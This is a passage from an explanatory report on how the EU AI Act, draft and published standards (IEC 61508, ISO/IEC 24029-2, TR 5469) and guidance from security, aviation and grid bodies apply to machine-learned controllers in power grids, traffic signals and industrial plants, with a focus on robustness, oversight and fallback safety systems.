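Advisory tools such as GridOptions are also hard to classify. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Yet the Commission excludes a tool that warns of power cuts from that category, partly because it only gives operators more options. McCann FitzGerald lists anomaly detection for load distribution and grid stability as high-risk, although it too can simply give an operator information.

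The guidelines won't be binding, and they may change. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a separate Commission report from May 2026, which mentions proposals to extend the category to systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. That would cover grid controllers much more clearly, but the Commission thought it was too early to amend the list.

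Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. Matching requirements are supposed to be added later to the laws for each sector. For aviation, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules, which leaves it some discretion.

The Omnibus also moved factory machinery into this group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

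| Learned controller | Position under the AI Act | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | High-risk in the draft guidelines, if the operator is a critical entity | December 2027 |
| Grid voltage or line switching | Unclear, with no matching example | December 2027, if high-risk |
| Advice to grid operators | Unclear, with examples on both sides | December 2027, if high-risk |
| Cars and trains | Sector laws, which are to adopt matching requirements | Set by those laws |
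| Factory machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements to be added | By August 2028 |
| Chemical processes | Not in Annex III, but laws on products such as pressure equipment may apply | August 2028, if high-risk |

### Robustness and oversight in the Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside it or in its surroundings, which is broad enough to cover a drifting sensor, a stuck valve or a change in the plant. A provider can count backup and fail-safe plans towards robustness, so a fallback controller would help. The article also requires appropriate measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

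The Act doesn't say how much robustness is enough. Tjhay and colleagues criticise it for lacking a method to measure robustness or deal with recovery. The provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, but a control problem often has no single correct answer to measure against. A useful figure for a feeder would be the hours its voltage spends outside the limits under stated disturbances. A provider might instead report how closely the neural network predicts an expert's commands, which was a poor guide to success on the simulated robot arms.

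Article 15 uses "feedback loops" in a narrower sense than control engineers do. The provision covers systems that keep learning in service, and is meant to reduce the risk that biased outputs could influence their later inputs. It doesn't apply to a controller that stopped learning before it was installed, even though each command from that controller also changes its next input.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able, where appropriate, to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every command, so supervision could be enough for a controller that acts every few minutes.

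Stopping a controller may be harder than overriding it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. If a plant drifts when nothing controls it, the provider would have to connect the stop button to a fallback controller that can take over at once.

### Standards still in draft

Harmonised standards are meant to turn these general duties into requirements a company can check. A company that follows one can get a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on several subjects, including robustness.

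Most of those standards were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. One on quality management had been published. Sources conflict on which draft covers robustness. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, a listing from the Serbian standards institute, describes a draft on accuracy and robustness whose comment period closed in January 2026, but the Luxembourg sheet gives the same number to a draft on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German catalogue entry, has "accuracy and robustness" in its title but transparency in its abstract.

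The robustness standard is meant to apply across sectors, so it is unlikely to specify how long a feeder may stay outside its voltage band or how many false readings a traffic signal must tolerate.

National bodies began reviewing the draft cybersecurity standard in May 2026, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft covers poisoned data and adversarial examples, and provides objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its aim, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

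To finish standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard when its review has a positive result, and to deal with the review's comments in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain a test that ignores feedback in the control loop, even if a power engineer pointed this out during the review.

The imbalance in robustness research also seems to extend to standards. The Luxembourg sheet lists planned standards for evaluating computer vision, language processing, classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, but none for evaluating control. It includes only the major standards, so it could have left out one for control.

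### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 can prove

The published standard closest to the subject is ISO/IEC 24029-2. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes its scope as choosing, applying and managing formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. Three of its properties matter for a controller:

- Stability means that the output stays consistent when the input varies.
- Sensitivity means how strongly the output responds to the input.
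- Reachability means whether the controller can end up in a failure state.

The scalar controller with the lowest gain would do well on stability and sensitivity but could fail on reachability because errors build up in its loop.

"Stability" here means a steady output, but control engineers use the word for a loop that settles. A supplier could truthfully call a controller stable in the first sense even if it makes the plant unstable.

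Tjhay and colleagues' criticism that the standard mainly suits classification and regression is therefore fair for stability and sensitivity. It is less fair for reachability, which they themselves use to assess whether a policy keeps a grid running. They also object that the standard has no performance metrics for its properties, so an engineer still has to decide what result is good enough. Proving reachability requires a model of the plant, and current closed-loop tools can handle only small networks.

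The Luxembourg sheet lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series as published and doesn't mention a successor. A separate series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, is in development.

### Functional safety

IEC 61508, which long predates the AI Act, is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when its pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, and higher levels require a lower risk of failure. For a function that operates continuously, even the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

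Hardware fails at random, so engineers can estimate how often it will fail. Software doesn't wear out, and the standard treats its failures as the result of mistakes in specification, design or coding. Engineers are expected to prevent them by writing down what the software must do, tracing each requirement through to the code, and checking every stage. A neural network doesn't fit this process well, because its designers can specify a reward but can't trace a voltage limit to particular weights. For every safety level except the lowest, the standard also recommends against using AI to correct faults.

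It is hard to prove by testing that dangerous failures are rare enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system has fewer than one per 100,000 hours, engineers would need to run it for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The result would also hold only if future conditions resembled those in the test, and an attacker could deliberately create different ones.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that affects one only indirectly. A small network whose whole control loop has been verified might fit Class II, but that would be much harder to justify for a large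 network trained only by reinforcement learning.

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series covers the same subject, but Portail Qualité listed it as under development in July 2026.

### Guidance from security, aviation and grid bodies

The most direct official advice on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the US. It recommends limiting AI's active control of infrastructure when no person is involved in the decisions, and setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation. The guidance is voluntary.

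Some of the guidance suits closed-loop control. Before using an AI system on a live plant, operators should test it elsewhere, eventually with real hardware connected, and check whether it responds in time. They should also train staff to compare its outputs with readings from other sensors. But the guidance doesn't specify which disturbances to test or what counts as a pass.

Other parts of the agencies' guidance suit a model that advises operators better than one that controls equipment. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back into it. That works for their main example, a model that predicts when a generator will need maintenance, but a learned controller has to send commands into the network.

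The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on how much authority the AI has. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers must define the operating conditions in advance and show that their data represent those conditions. This would help reveal problems like the voltage controllers' failure on a winter day. However, the paper doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which most of the controllers described here use.

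In North America, the grid reliability body NERC has mandatory standards for control rooms. One of them, PER-003, requires certified operators in real-time operating positions, but it does not cover the robustness of the software they use.

### Advice only, or control with safeguards?

These gaps are one reason to keep learned controllers in advisory roles for now, so that a person can catch a mistake before it reaches an actuator. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They add that AI decisions are hard to audit, that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing.

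The argument for allowing control now is that engineers already know how to use components they can't fully trust. IEC 61508 lets them treat the controller as an ordinary control system and put the safety function in separate equipment. They then can't claim that the controller fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours, so the separate equipment must be reliable enough to cover its failures. On this view, nobody needs to certify the neural network. In the cooling trials, engineers similarly placed limits and conventional controls around the learned part.

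Supporters of this approach can also point out that a plant loses the energy savings while it waits, and that an advisory system produces little evidence about how its errors would build up if it controlled the plant itself. If standards bodies want that evidence before they write a standard for control, someone has to run learned controllers under supervision first.

The existing approach works only if engineers know how often the safety system will have to act. Suppose it fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If a conventional controller needs it once in ten years, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. With a learned controller that needs the same safety system once a month, an accident happens about once in eight years. Robustness tests are therefore still necessary to help engineers estimate how often it will be needed.

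The calculation also assumes that whatever misleads the controller doesn't disable the safety system. This assumption is more likely to hold if the two have separate sensors and wiring, and a chemical plant with independent interlocks and a tested shutdown procedure may be able to justify a learned controller this way. The case is harder to make for a transmission grid. Its relays can black out a region even when they work perfectly, so they can't be the only protection against a controller that keeps making bad decisions.
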